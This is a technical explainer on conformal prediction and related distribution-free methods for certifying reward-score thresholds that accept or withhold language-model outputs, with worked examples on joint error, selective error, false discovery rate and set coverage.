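# Conformal and distribution-free guarantees for accepting outputs by reward score

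## What a distribution-free guarantee on a reward score says

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a number, the reward score, that estimates the output's quality. Developers use reward scores to train language models and, after training, to filter or choose outputs. A system that filters outputs accepts one if its score is above a threshold. Otherwise it withholds the output, generates another, or passes the prompt to a person. Conformal prediction and methods based on it use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps a chosen error rate below a chosen level. Statisticians call this bound distribution-free because it holds for any distribution of prompts and outputs. It also holds for finite samples, even if the reward model is poor.

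An output is acceptable if it meets the true quality standard according to a trusted label, such as a human grade or a checked answer. The policy is the model plus its procedure for sampling and selecting outputs. One common selection procedure, best-of-n, samples n candidates for a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward score. The calibration set consists of labelled examples held out from training and used only to set the threshold. A certificate is a threshold that comes with a guarantee, and a procedure abstains if it issues no certificate.

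### A ranking without a zero point

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the scores until their differences predict the picks. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that output a beats output b on prompt x a logistic function of r(x, a) − r(x, b). Adding 10 to both scores leaves this probability unchanged. Rho and Lee (2025) conclude in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that comparison data fix the reward only up to an arbitrary constant, so the model can rank outputs but cannot determine whether any of them is acceptable. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators don't compare outputs across prompts (own derivation, from the formula above). A score of 3 on a spelling question may therefore not represent the same quality as a score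 of 3 on a question about drug doses.

Best-of-n has the same gap. When all n candidates for a hard prompt fail, it still returns the least bad one. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of false acceptances, where the top-ranked candidate still misses the minimum standard, more than doubled as n went from 1 to 32. To fix this, they let annotators reject every candidate, and the model treats rejection as one more option whose score is defined as zero. A positive score then means that the output meets the annotator's standard for that prompt. With this zero point and a rule that stops sampling once a candidate's score passes a calibrated threshold, false acceptances fell by 70% on a film-review sentiment task.

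An anchored zero is still a fitted estimate. Rho and Lee acknowledge that each training label is one annotator's noisy choice and only a proxy for the quality they want to predict. Fitting alone does not limit how often outputs with positive scores are unacceptable.

There are many ways to choose a threshold. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the asset manager BlackRock, collects several for scores that rate language-model outputs. One takes the mean score plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, which requires roughly normal data but no labels. The printed formula divides by the square root of the sample size, so it gives a range for the average score and is little help in predicting the next output's score. Another method puts the threshold at the low point between two peaks in the score distribution. A third uses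 labelled data to plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate and picks a point on the curve, such as the one where 5% of the unacceptable outputs are accepted. That is sensible, but the 5% is the rate in that particular sample, with no allowance for chance when the sample is small. The paper also lists conformal prediction, the only one of these methods with a finite-sample guarantee under one stated assumption.

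### Exchangeability

The guarantee requires exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random variables Z1 to Zm as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card gives information about the next. The textbook also gives an example of neither kind, in which two binary variables take the values (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. The variables differ three times out of four, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

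The proofs use a consequence of exchangeability. If we know the collection of values but not their order, the last value is equally likely to be any member of the collection. In that sense, the new output that a system must judge is a random pick from a group made up of that output and the calibration outputs.

For a reward threshold, the exchangeability assumption covers the whole pipeline. Prompts must come from the same stream in calibration and in use, the same policy must produce the outputs, and the labels must apply the same standard. The reward model must also stay frozen. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that when a loss depends on a trained model, the model stays fixed and exchangeability must hold conditionally on its training data. A developer who tunes the reward model on the calibration set breaks the assumption.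 So does one who calibrates on single samples and then deploys best-of-n, because the highest-scoring of n samples does not follow the same distribution as a single sample.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used conformal procedure produces sets of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it in a few steps. Here, alpha is the error rate the user will tolerate, and m is the number of calibration examples, since n is already the number of candidates in best-of-n.

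1. Train a model on other data and freeze it.
2. Choose a conformal score s(x, y) that grows as answer y fits input x worse. For a classifier this can be one minus the probability that the model gives to class y.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the m calibration examples and sort the results. Let k be (m + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest score.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose conformal score is at most q.

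The returned set then contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − alpha. This probability is the set's coverage.

The proof ranks the new example's score among the m calibration scores, assuming no ties. Exchangeability makes each of the m + 1 possible ranks equally likely. The new score is therefore at or below the k-th smallest calibration score with probability exactly k/(m + 1), and step 3 picks the smallest k that makes this fraction at least 1 − alpha. The argument doesn't depend on the model or the shape of the distribution.

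The "+ 1" counts the new example, and leaving it out lowers coverage. With 50 calibration examples and alpha at 0.1, the naive 90% quantile is the 45th smallest score, which gives coverage of 45/51, or 88%. The corrected rule uses the 46th and gives 90.2%. With 9 examples and alpha at 0.05, the formula requires the 10th smallest of 9 scores, which doesn't exist, so q is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. These figures are my own arithmetic.

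Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but that the prediction sets then become too large to be useful. Similarly, when an acceptance threshold relies on a poor reward model, the error bound still holds, but the system can accept a smaller share of outputs.

### Conformal risk control and a calibration set of 99

Coverage is a yes-or-no matter about sets, while a filter needs a bound on the harm done by what it lets through. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the split conformal argument to the expected value of any loss that meets a few conditions. The loss must have an upper limit B. It must never increase as the threshold becomes stricter. And at the strictest setting it must be no larger than alpha. The rule is to take the least strict threshold at which

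(sum of the calibration losses + B) / (m + 1) ≤ alpha.

For reward scores, the natural loss is 1 if the system accepts an unacceptable output and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the loss never increases, and a threshold above every score accepts nothing and has zero loss. The expected loss is the joint error, the probability that an output is both accepted and unacceptable. If k is the number of unacceptable calibration outputs that score above the threshold, the rule becomes (k + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ alpha.

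Suppose there are 99 labelled outputs and alpha = 0.05. Accepting four unacceptable outputs gives (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05, which passes, and accepting five gives 0.06, which fails. The rule therefore picks the lowest threshold that lets through at most four. If the five highest reward scores among the unacceptable outputs are 4.1, 3.8, 3.5, 3.1 and 2.6, the threshold is 2.6, and the system accepts every output that scores strictly higher. The number of acceptable outputs above 2.6 does not affect the calculation (own arithmetic; the scores are invented).

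This is easiest to see if we suppose that the label of the 100th output, the new one, is also known. We could then find the lowest threshold that accepts at most five unacceptable outputs among the 100. That threshold doesn't depend on which output is new. By exchangeability, the new output is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the probability that it is unacceptable but accepted at this threshold is at most 5 in 100. The actual rule does not use the new label, so it counts the new output as an error in advance, which is the "+ 1" in the numerator. Its threshold is therefore never lower than the hypothetical one, and because raising the threshold never adds errors, the same bound holds for the actual rule.

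Angelopoulos and colleagues show that risk control and split conformal prediction are the same algorithm for yes-or-no losses. In the example, each acceptable output gets a conformal score of minus infinity, and each unacceptable output gets its reward score. The certified threshold is then the 95th smallest of the 99 conformal scores, the same threshold the rank argument gives (own derivation). The wider framework of risk control is useful when errors vary in degree, for instance when the loss is a harm rating between 0 and 1.

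The bound is also fairly tight. With continuous independent losses, the expected loss cannot fall more than 2B/(m + 1) below alpha. "Conformal Risk Control" reports an experiment on outlining gut polyps in medical images, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10% missed polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. On an 80-class image-labelling task with 4,000 calibration images, the average was 9.96% and the standard deviation 0.52 points. Both averages are below the 10% target, but they are so close to it, relative to the spread, that many individual splits must have exceeded it.

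### Learn-then-Test

Risk can exceed the target in a single split without violating the guarantee, because conformal risk control bounds an average over calibration draws as well as over new outputs. A developer, however, has only one calibration set and must use the threshold it yields. Angelopoulos and Bates show that in split conformal prediction, the coverage from one calibration set follows an exact Beta distribution. With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration examples, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, and they suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes.

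With 99 calibration outputs, the true joint error at the certified threshold depends far more on which outputs are drawn. If the policy's unacceptable rate is above 5% and no scores tie, this error exceeds 5% in about 44% of calibration draws, which is the probability that a binomial count with 99 trials and success probability 0.05 is four or fewer (own arithmetic).

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − delta, the chosen threshold has a true error rate of at most alpha, where delta is the tolerated probability of drawing a misleading calibration sample. The developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. For each candidate, the procedure tests the null hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds alpha. It does this by computing a p-value, a bound on the probability of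 seeing so few errors if the null were true. Rejecting the null certifies the threshold. If no null is rejected, the procedure abstains.

Testing more thresholds raises the chance of certifying a bad one by luck, so the procedure must keep the probability of any false certification at or below delta. The Bonferroni correction does this by certifying a threshold only if its p-value is below delta divided by the number of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division by testing thresholds in a set order, each at the full level delta, and stopping at the first failure. It starts with the strictest threshold, which is the most likely to pass, and works downward. Any order is valid if it was chosen without looking at the calibration labels, but with a bad order the procedure may stop early and certify few thresholds.

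On the same 99 outputs, with alpha = 0.05 and delta = 0.1, the binomial p-value is 0.6% for a threshold that accepts no unacceptable outputs, 3.9% for one that accepts one and 12.2% for one that accepts two. Fixed-sequence testing can therefore certify a threshold that accepts at most one unacceptable output, whereas conformal risk control allowed four. A Bonferroni correction over 20 candidates needs a p-value below 0.5%, so the procedure abstains even if a threshold accepts no unacceptable outputs. The relative gap between risk control and fixed-sequence testing narrows with more labels. With 999 outputs, risk control allows 49 unacceptable outputs and fixed-sequence testing allows 40 (own arithmetic).

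The stricter guarantee can be tight. In one Learn-then-Test experiment, which combined detecting out-of-distribution images with a coverage guarantee on CIFAR-10, a refined version of the sequential test violated its limits in 10% of data splits when delta was 10%. Learn then Test assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability. In return, the loss can go both up and down as the threshold rises, and a developer can choose any certified threshold, even by reusing the same data.

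### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

So far, "error rate" has meant the joint error. This is the easiest error rate to bound, but a reader who sees "5% error, guaranteed" probably has a different one in mind. At least four different guarantees in this literature have similar names.

| Guarantee | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| Joint error | Probability that an output is accepted and unacceptable |
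| Selective error | Probability that an output is unacceptable, given that it was accepted |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Expected share of unacceptable outputs among those accepted in a batch, with an empty batch counting as zero |
| Set coverage | Probability that a set of outputs contains at least one acceptable one |

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, write selective error as joint error divided by the acceptance rate, the share of outputs accepted. If the 99-output certificate holds at a joint error of 5% and the system accepts 20% of outputs, the selective error is 5%/20% = 25%, so one accepted answer in four may be unacceptable. For a fixed joint error, selective error rises as the acceptance rate falls. A system that accepts only 5% of outputs meets a 5% joint error bound even if every output it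 accepts is unacceptable (own arithmetic).

People who read the accepted answers care about selective error, but someone who counts failures across all traffic, where a rejected output does no harm, may reasonably want the joint error. Problems arise when a developer certifies one of these and a user thinks the guarantee covers the other.

Certifying selective error directly takes more labels, because only accepted outputs count as evidence. Showing with 90% confidence that it is at most 5% at a single threshold requires 45 accepted calibration outputs, all of them acceptable, since 0.95 to the power 45 is just under 0.1. At a 20% acceptance rate, that means about 225 labelled outputs. With about 20 acceptances, the 99-output set could at best certify a selective error of about 11% (own arithmetic). The rule behind the 99-output example also doesn't apply here, because selective error is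 not monotone: raising the threshold can reject an acceptable output and so increase the share of unacceptable outputs among those still accepted.

Learn-then-Test does not have this difficulty. It controls this same quantity, the error among only the images that pass the threshold, on the image set ImageNet, with 5,000 calibration images, alpha at 0.15 and delta at 0.1. It excludes any threshold that fewer than 25 calibration images passed.

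Dong and Shinnou do much the same for question answering with language models. For each of K thresholds on a grid, they compute an upper confidence bound, at level delta/K, on the error among accepted answers. Of the thresholds whose bound is below alpha, they choose the one that accepts the most answers. Their theorem is safer to implement than their printed algorithm, which uses delta instead of delta/K and scans the calibration scores instead of a grid fixed in advance. With 20 thresholds, using delta/K raises the minimum number of error-free acceptances needed from 45 to 104 (own arithmetic). They state that they assume exchangeability, but the binomial step of their proof relies on independent draws, as Learn-then-Test does.

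The name "false discovery rate" (FDR) adds to the confusion because it is used in three senses. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses it for selective error, the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system answered. The Learn-then-Test paper uses it for the expected share of wrong labels in the label set of one image. In the table, FDR is the expected share of unacceptable outputs among those a system accepts from a batch of, say, 1,000 prompts.

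If the threshold is fixed and the prompts are independent, batch FDR equals selective error times the probability that the batch contains at least one accepted output. With ten prompts, a 20% acceptance rate and a selective error of 25%, batch FDR is 22%. FDR and selective error can differ widely when the threshold depends on the batch. For example, a procedure might accept one unacceptable output in half of all batches and 99 acceptable outputs in the other half. Pooled over many batches, 1% of accepted outputs would be unacceptable, but the FDR would be 50%, because in half of the batches every accepted output is unacceptable (own arithmetic).

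Set coverage is a different guarantee, which applies to several sampled answers to a prompt returned together. At least one of them is acceptable with probability 1 − alpha, but the guarantee does not identify which. A set of 20 with a single acceptable answer satisfies it, and an answer picked at random from that set is unacceptable 19 times in 20. Lee and colleagues observe that somebody still has to choose from such a set before acting on it, and that the choice can introduce selection bias. Set coverage therefore suits settings where a person or a reliable checker examines the candidates, such as a test suite that runs each proposed program.

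### Averages over prompts

All four guarantees hold on average over the prompts that the system receives, not for each particular prompt, so they can hold even when the system fails for an entire group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. Conditional coverage, which means coverage at the stated level for every input, is impossible to guarantee in general without further assumptions.

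If the joint error is 5%, 10% of prompts are hard, and all the errors fall on those prompts, the system returns an unacceptable answer to half of them and the certificate still holds (own arithmetic). This can happen with reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores include an arbitrary constant that may vary by prompt. A single threshold for all prompts can therefore be lenient where the constant is high. Calibration won't reveal the problem because it measures only the total error.

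Developers can partly address this by calibrating separately within groups they can name in advance, such as coding questions and medical questions, so that the bound holds on average inside each group. Each group then needs its own labels. At alpha = 0.05, conformal risk control cannot accept anything in a group with m < 19 labelled outputs, because 1/(m + 1) exceeds 0.05 even if none of them are errors (own arithmetic). The guarantee for the medical group is still an average over all its prompts, so it does not separately bound the error rate for patients with a rare condition.

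## Conformal language modeling: sampling until the set holds an acceptable answer

Split conformal prediction returns every answer whose conformal score is low enough. That works for a classifier with a few hundred labels, but a language model has too many possible outputs to list and score. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) instead calibrate a stopping rule. Their system draws outputs one at a time and stops when the set it has collected probably contains an acceptable one, so the guarantee is set coverage.

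### The sampling loop

For each prompt, the system repeats these steps:

1. Draw an output from the policy.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low, or if it is too similar to an output already in the set.
3. Otherwise add it to the set and compute a score for the whole set.
4. Stop if the set score has reached the stopping value. In any case, stop after 20 draws.

The developer has to calibrate the minimum quality, the maximum similarity and the stopping value. Quach and colleagues use the model's own likelihood for an output, adjusted for length, as the quality score. A reward score could replace it if the reward model stays frozen. For the set score, they try the number of draws, the highest quality in the set and the sum of the qualities.

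If every draw were acceptable with the same known probability p, independently of the others, the system could stop after a fixed number of draws, log(alpha)/log(1 − p) rounded up. With p = 0.3 and alpha = 0.1 that is 7 draws, because the chance that all seven fail is 0.7 to the power 7, or 8% (own arithmetic, from their formula). In practice p is unknown and differs between prompts, so the stopping value has to come from labelled data.

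### Two probabilities and three settings

The guarantee is

P[ P(the set for a new prompt contains an acceptable output | calibration set) ≥ 1 − alpha ] ≥ 1 − delta.

The inner probability is over new prompts and the outputs drawn for them, with the calibrated settings held fixed, and the outer probability is over draws of the calibration set. With alpha = 0.3 and delta = 0.05, at most one calibration set in 20 leads to settings whose output sets lack an acceptable answer for more than 30% of new prompts.

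Quach and colleagues choose the settings with Learn-then-Test, where each candidate is a triple of numbers instead of a single threshold. A triple's loss on a calibration prompt is 1 if the loop ends without an acceptable output in the set. With 100 calibration prompts and the same alpha and delta, a triple passes its test if at most 22 of the 100 sets lack an acceptable output (own arithmetic).

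Ten values for each setting make 1,000 triples, and a Bonferroni correction would then require a p-value below 0.00005 (own arithmetic). Pareto Testing avoids this by using some of the labelled prompts to find a good test order. On these prompts, the developer estimates each triple's miss rate and its inefficiency, which combines the average set size with the share of draws made after an acceptable output appeared. The developer drops any triple that another one beats on both measures. Fixed-sequence testing then runs on the remaining prompts, starting with the triple that has the lowest estimated miss rate. Among the triples that pass, the developer picks the one with the lowest inefficiency.

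### Why the repeated draws do no harm

Sampling until a score passes does not break exchangeability here, because the unit of calibration is the prompt. The developer runs the complete loop on each calibration prompt, with the same policy, scores and draw limit as in deployment, and records one result, a hit or a miss. Exchangeability would break if the developer calibrated a threshold on single outputs and then resampled until one passed.

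The steps within a prompt can depend on each other in any way. For instance, whether the loop keeps the fifth output depends on the first four. The binomial test requires only that the hits and misses across prompts be independent draws from one distribution, and they are, because the prompts are independent and the loop runs separately on each.

Calibrating on 500 prompts with 20 draws each provides only 500 observations, even if someone had to label 10,000 outputs (own arithmetic). The guarantee covers only the loop that the developer calibrated, so a new sampling temperature or draw limit requires a new calibration. Quach and colleagues say their assumption excludes conversations with several turns, where each prompt depends on earlier ones.

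### Results on three tasks

The experiments used models that are small by current standards:

- GPT-2 small, attached to an image encoder, wrote reports on chest X-rays. A report was acceptable if an automatic labeller called CheXbert assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report.
- T5-XL, with about 3 billion parameters, summarised news articles. A summary was acceptable if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, was at least 0.35 against a human summary.
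- LLaMA-13B answered questions from the TriviaQA dataset, where an answer had to match a reference exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation.

Over 100 random splits per task, with delta at 0.05, the average miss rate was often close to alpha and never exceeded it. On TriviaQA, the two set scores based on likelihood gave sets less than half as large as those from a fixed number of draws, averaged over the range of alpha. On the two tasks with longer outputs, a fixed number of draws gave sets of competitive size, but stopping based on the highest quality in the set wasted far fewer draws.

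Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, reran the method with 600 calibration prompts and alpha set to 0.3. They used the smaller LLaMA-2 7B for TriviaQA and a looser label for the X-ray reports. The sets held an average of 2.0 answers per question on TriviaQA and 14.4 reports per X-ray.

Sometimes no triple passes and the procedure abstains, often because of the draw limit. If 35% of prompts yield nothing acceptable in 20 draws, no stopping rule can bring the miss rate down to 30%. In Kladny and colleagues' X-ray experiment, 24% of calibrations ended without a certificate, and lowering the limit to 10 draws raised this to 82%. A classifier can fall back on returning every label, but the set of all possible strings is too large to return. The developer can allow more draws, use a better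 model, collect more labels or tolerate a higher alpha. Retrying with a higher alpha on the same labels adds tests that the multiple-testing correction must count (own derivation).

### One acceptable answer somewhere in the set

With set coverage, the user still has to work out which answer in the set is acceptable. In Kladny and colleagues' rerun, conformal language modeling returned nine answers to a TriviaQA question about which US military branch dates its founding to 14 December 1636, including the US Navy and the Salvation Army. Only the National Guard was correct, but the set counts as a success because it contains that answer.

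The highest-scoring member of the set may be unacceptable. For an article about hormone therapy for prostate cancer, Quach and colleagues' system returned two summaries, an acceptable one that scored 0.51 and an unacceptable one that scored 0.91.

The answer that completes a set is acceptable only according to the label. In one X-ray example, the loop stopped at a report that placed scarring in the wrong lung. The set still counted as a hit because CheXbert, which supplied the label, does not distinguish left from right. A label stricter than the true standard preserves the guarantee, as Quach and colleagues prove, but a more lenient one like this does not.

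A second calibrated threshold selects individual sentences from the outputs so that, with probability at least 1 − alpha, every selected sentence is correct. This holds with confidence 1 − delta over calibration draws. Selecting no sentences also satisfies the guarantee, and in one example where all five X-ray reports were unacceptable, no sentence passed. The correctness label is also weak. A sentence counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score against some reference sentence is above 0.4, and "There is an effusion" scores 0.75 against the contradictory "There is no effusion" (own arithmetic).

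*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) aims to bound the probability that a single response is correct, given that it was accepted. The rule accepts a response if the product of its step scores is at least 1 − alpha. The proof treats this product as the true probability that the response is correct, given what the system has seen of it. A learned score meets this condition only if it is perfectly calibrated, whereas Quach and colleagues' guarantee holds for any score.

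### SCOPE-Gen: sample first, then filter

Calibrating the loop can require 20 labels per prompt, which is expensive if the labeller is a doctor. Kladny and colleagues reduce the number of labels with SCOPE-Gen, which splits the process into three stages. The first stage draws outputs until a running score passes a threshold. A diversity filter then rebuilds the set by repeatedly adding the output least similar to those already kept, and stops at its own threshold. Finally, a quality filter rebuilds the set in the same way, but adds outputs in order of quality.

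The set grows in a definite order at every stage, so once it reaches an acceptable output it always contains one, and the labeller can stop there. Each stage has one threshold, and a longer set never increases the loss, so split conformal prediction can calibrate each stage on its own third of the labelled prompts. The filters are calibrated only on prompts whose incoming set contained an acceptable output.

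The probability that the final set contains an acceptable output is then the product of three probabilities: that the first stage finds one, that the first filter keeps one, and that the second filter keeps one. For alpha = 0.3, the main experiments allow the first stage to miss on 24.8% of prompts and each filter to remove every acceptable output in 3.5% of the remaining cases. The product is 0.752 × 0.965 × 0.965 ≈ 0.70 (own arithmetic, from the paper's formula).

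SCOPE-Gen's guarantee holds on average over calibration draws, so it is weaker than that of conformal language modeling, which bounds the miss rate at a chosen confidence level. A miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, for example, implies average coverage of at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. For a fair comparison, Kladny and colleagues tuned alpha and delta in conformal language modeling so that both methods guaranteed average coverage of 70%. In each cell below, the first figure is for conformal language modeling and the second for SCOPE-Gen. The molecule task was to restore a missing atom.

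| Task | Labels per calibration prompt | Average set size | Calibrations with no certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.6 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 1.2 | 0% / 0% |
| X-ray reports | 20.0 / 4.2 | 14.4 / 7.4 | 24.0% / 20.3% |
| News summaries | 20.0 / 3.5 | 6.7 / 3.7 | 2.3% / 5.7% |
| Molecules | 19.3 / 8.6 | 17.4 / 9.4 | 9.7% / 9.7% |

The saving in labels is large, but all the labels in these experiments were automatic, so no expert's time was saved. SCOPE-Gen's advantage in set size depends on the set score. When both methods scored a set by the highest quality in it, conformal language modeling sometimes returned smaller sets. Splitting the calibration data also leaves less for each stage. This may be why, on news summaries, SCOPE-Gen returned 3.7 summaries on average with its filters but 3.3 without them, when the first stage could use all the data.

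### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

Both methods apply the same settings to every prompt, and their coverage holds only on average over prompts. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, draw a fixed number of candidates, score each with a verifier, and keep those that pass a threshold. They compute the threshold for each prompt from its features, such as the average score of its candidates.

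For each calibration prompt, the method records the best score among the acceptable candidates. The set contains an acceptable candidate exactly when the threshold admits the one with this score. The method then fits a quantile regression to predict a chosen percentile of the best score from the features. The new prompt's best score is unknown, so the fit includes a trial value for it. The threshold is the most lenient trial value that lies within the limit fitted with that value included. Including the new prompt serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in split conformal prediction.

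The resulting coverage holds for any non-negative weighting of prompts that is a linear combination of the features. If the features mark groups, such as coding and medical prompts, each group gets coverage of at least 1 − alpha, averaged over calibration draws. If the features are the average score and its square, the guarantee covers certain weighted averages over prompts but not each level of difficulty separately. The theorem also needs an unstated condition, that enough prompts have an acceptable candidate among those drawn. If 30% of prompts have none, no threshold can give 90% coverage (own derivation). Quach and colleagues' procedure would abstain here.

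A second version subtracts a margin from alpha to obtain a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − delta over calibration draws. The margin shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of calibration prompts. This version assumes that the distribution of best scores is smooth, so it is not fully distribution-free. Its bound is again an average over all prompts.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ye and colleagues sampled five answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, targeting 95% coverage. A single threshold for all problems reached 95.1% coverage overall but only 79.9% in the worst of five difficulty groups. The second version, keeping its full sets, raised worst-group coverage to 88.8%. Both returned more than 4.5 of the five candidates on average.

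The simplest baseline, returning only the top candidate, did surprisingly well, with 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst group. Returning nearly all five candidates raised coverage on the hardest problems by about two points. A likely reason is that reward scores are hard to compare across problems, so a shared threshold has to be very lenient (own inference).

Ye and colleagues' default method shrinks each accepted set by dropping every answer sampled after the best-scoring one. This step can discard acceptable answers, and the theorem does not cover it. On TriviaQA, with a target of 80% coverage, the default method reached 76.2% with 1.2 answers per set. The second version, which keeps the full set, reached 80.1% with 1.7 answers per set.

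## Conformal alignment: releasing only outputs predicted to pass

With set coverage, the user still has to find the acceptable answer in the set. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, reran conformal language modeling on TriviaQA and found that more than 40% of the sets held at least four distinct answers. For nearly 30% of the questions, less than a fifth of the set was acceptable. Their method takes one output per prompt and either accepts it or passes the prompt to a person. It controls the false discovery rate (FDR) of a batch.

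### From labelled prompts to a frozen score

The method has five steps:

1. Collect prompts that come with a reference, such as a radiologist's report on an X-ray. Generate one output for each prompt and compare it with the reference. The result is the output's alignment score, and the output is acceptable if this score is above a fixed cut-off.
2. Split the labelled prompts at random into a training set and a calibration set.
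3. On the training set, fit a model that predicts without the reference whether an output is acceptable. Its prediction is the reward score. Freeze the model.
4. Compute the reward score of every calibration output and of every output in the new batch.
5. Turn each new reward score into a p-value, and use the p-values of the whole batch to decide which outputs to accept.

The model in step 3 can be as simple as a logistic regression, but it must be fixed before calibration.

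In the question-answering experiments, the language model draws 20 answers per question. The system always assesses the first answer and uses the other 19 only to help measure how consistent the model is, so this is not best-of-20.

### The conformal p-value

With m calibration outputs, the p-value of a new output is

p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (m + 1).

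A small p-value means that few unacceptable outputs scored as high as the new one. For any t fixed in advance, the probability that an output is unacceptable and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. Accepting every output with p ≤ alpha therefore keeps the joint error at or below alpha. This rule is the same as conformal risk control. With the 99 calibration outputs used earlier and alpha at 0.05, it accepts every output that scores above 2.6.

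The denominator counts all calibration outputs, including the acceptable ones. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) counts only the mislabelled calibration examples, which makes the p-value valid conditional on the new example being mislabelled. This property is stronger, but it makes the p-values larger. If 29 of 99 calibration outputs are unacceptable, the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/100 to 1/30 (own arithmetic), so this version needs a minimum number of calibration errors before it can accept anything.

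### A batch of ten by hand

Gui and colleagues control FDR instead of joint error by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most alpha × k / (batch size), and accepts the outputs with the k smallest p-values.

Among the same 99 calibration outputs, the five highest-scoring unacceptable ones have invented scores of 4.1, 3.8, 3.5, 3.1 and 2.6. For a batch of ten and alpha = 0.1, the cut-off for the k-th p-value is 0.01 × k (own arithmetic).

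| k | Reward score | Unacceptable calibration outputs scoring as high | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 to 10 | below 2 | 10 or more | 0.11 or more | 0.06 to 0.10 |

The system accepts every output up to the largest k whose p-value is at or below its cut-off. Here k is 5, so it accepts the top five outputs, including the first, even though the first p-value is above its cut-off.

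The rule amounts to estimating the FDR at each possible threshold. Four of the 99 calibration outputs are unacceptable and score at least 2.9. Counting the new output as a fifth gives 5 in 100, so a batch of ten should contain about 0.5 such outputs. The system accepts five outputs at this threshold, so the estimated FDR is 0.5/5, or 10%. At a threshold of 4.0, the expected number falls to 0.2, but the system would accept only one output, so the estimate rises to 20%.

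The decision on one output therefore depends on the rest of the batch. If the other nine outputs all had p-values above 0.10, the output that scored 4.0 would need a p-value of 0.01 or less to be accepted. Its p-value is higher than that, so the system would accept nothing.

The procedure also has to wait until the batch is complete. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) adapts conformal alignment to answers that arrive one at a time. It allows the system to reject an answer it accepted earlier, which helps only if nobody has acted on the answer yet. The evaluation on TriviaQA and CoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, used 400 examples for training, 400 for calibration and 200 for testing.

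### The FDR guarantee

Gui and colleagues prove that FDR is at most alpha if each new prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, given the other new prompts, and no two reward scores tie. The proof comes from conformal selection, a method that Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès published in 2023 for problems such as choosing drug candidates.

Suppose the number of accepted outputs, R, were fixed in advance. In a batch of ten, the system accepts an output only if its p-value is at most alpha × R/10. The probability that an output is unacceptable and meets this condition is at most alpha × R/10, and when that happens it adds 1/R to the share of errors. Its expected contribution is therefore at most alpha/10, and the ten outputs together contribute at most alpha. R actually depends on the data, but when the system accepts an unacceptable output, we can work out R from the pool of that output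 and the calibration outputs without knowing which member of the pool is new. Exchangeability then gives the same bound (own sketch of the argument).

FDR is an average over both batches and calibration sets, so it guarantees little about any one batch. In the example, the share of errors among five accepted outputs is always a multiple of 20%, so it can never be 10%. An FDR of 10% allows half or more of the accepted outputs to be unacceptable in one batch out of five (own arithmetic, from Markov's inequality). As with conformal risk control, an unlucky calibration set can also push the error above the target, in this case for batch after batch.

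Other methods address this gap. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) cites recent work by Jin and colleagues that bounds the actual share of errors in a batch. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which sets its threshold using upper confidence bounds on the error rate among accepted answers, much as Dong and Shinnou do.

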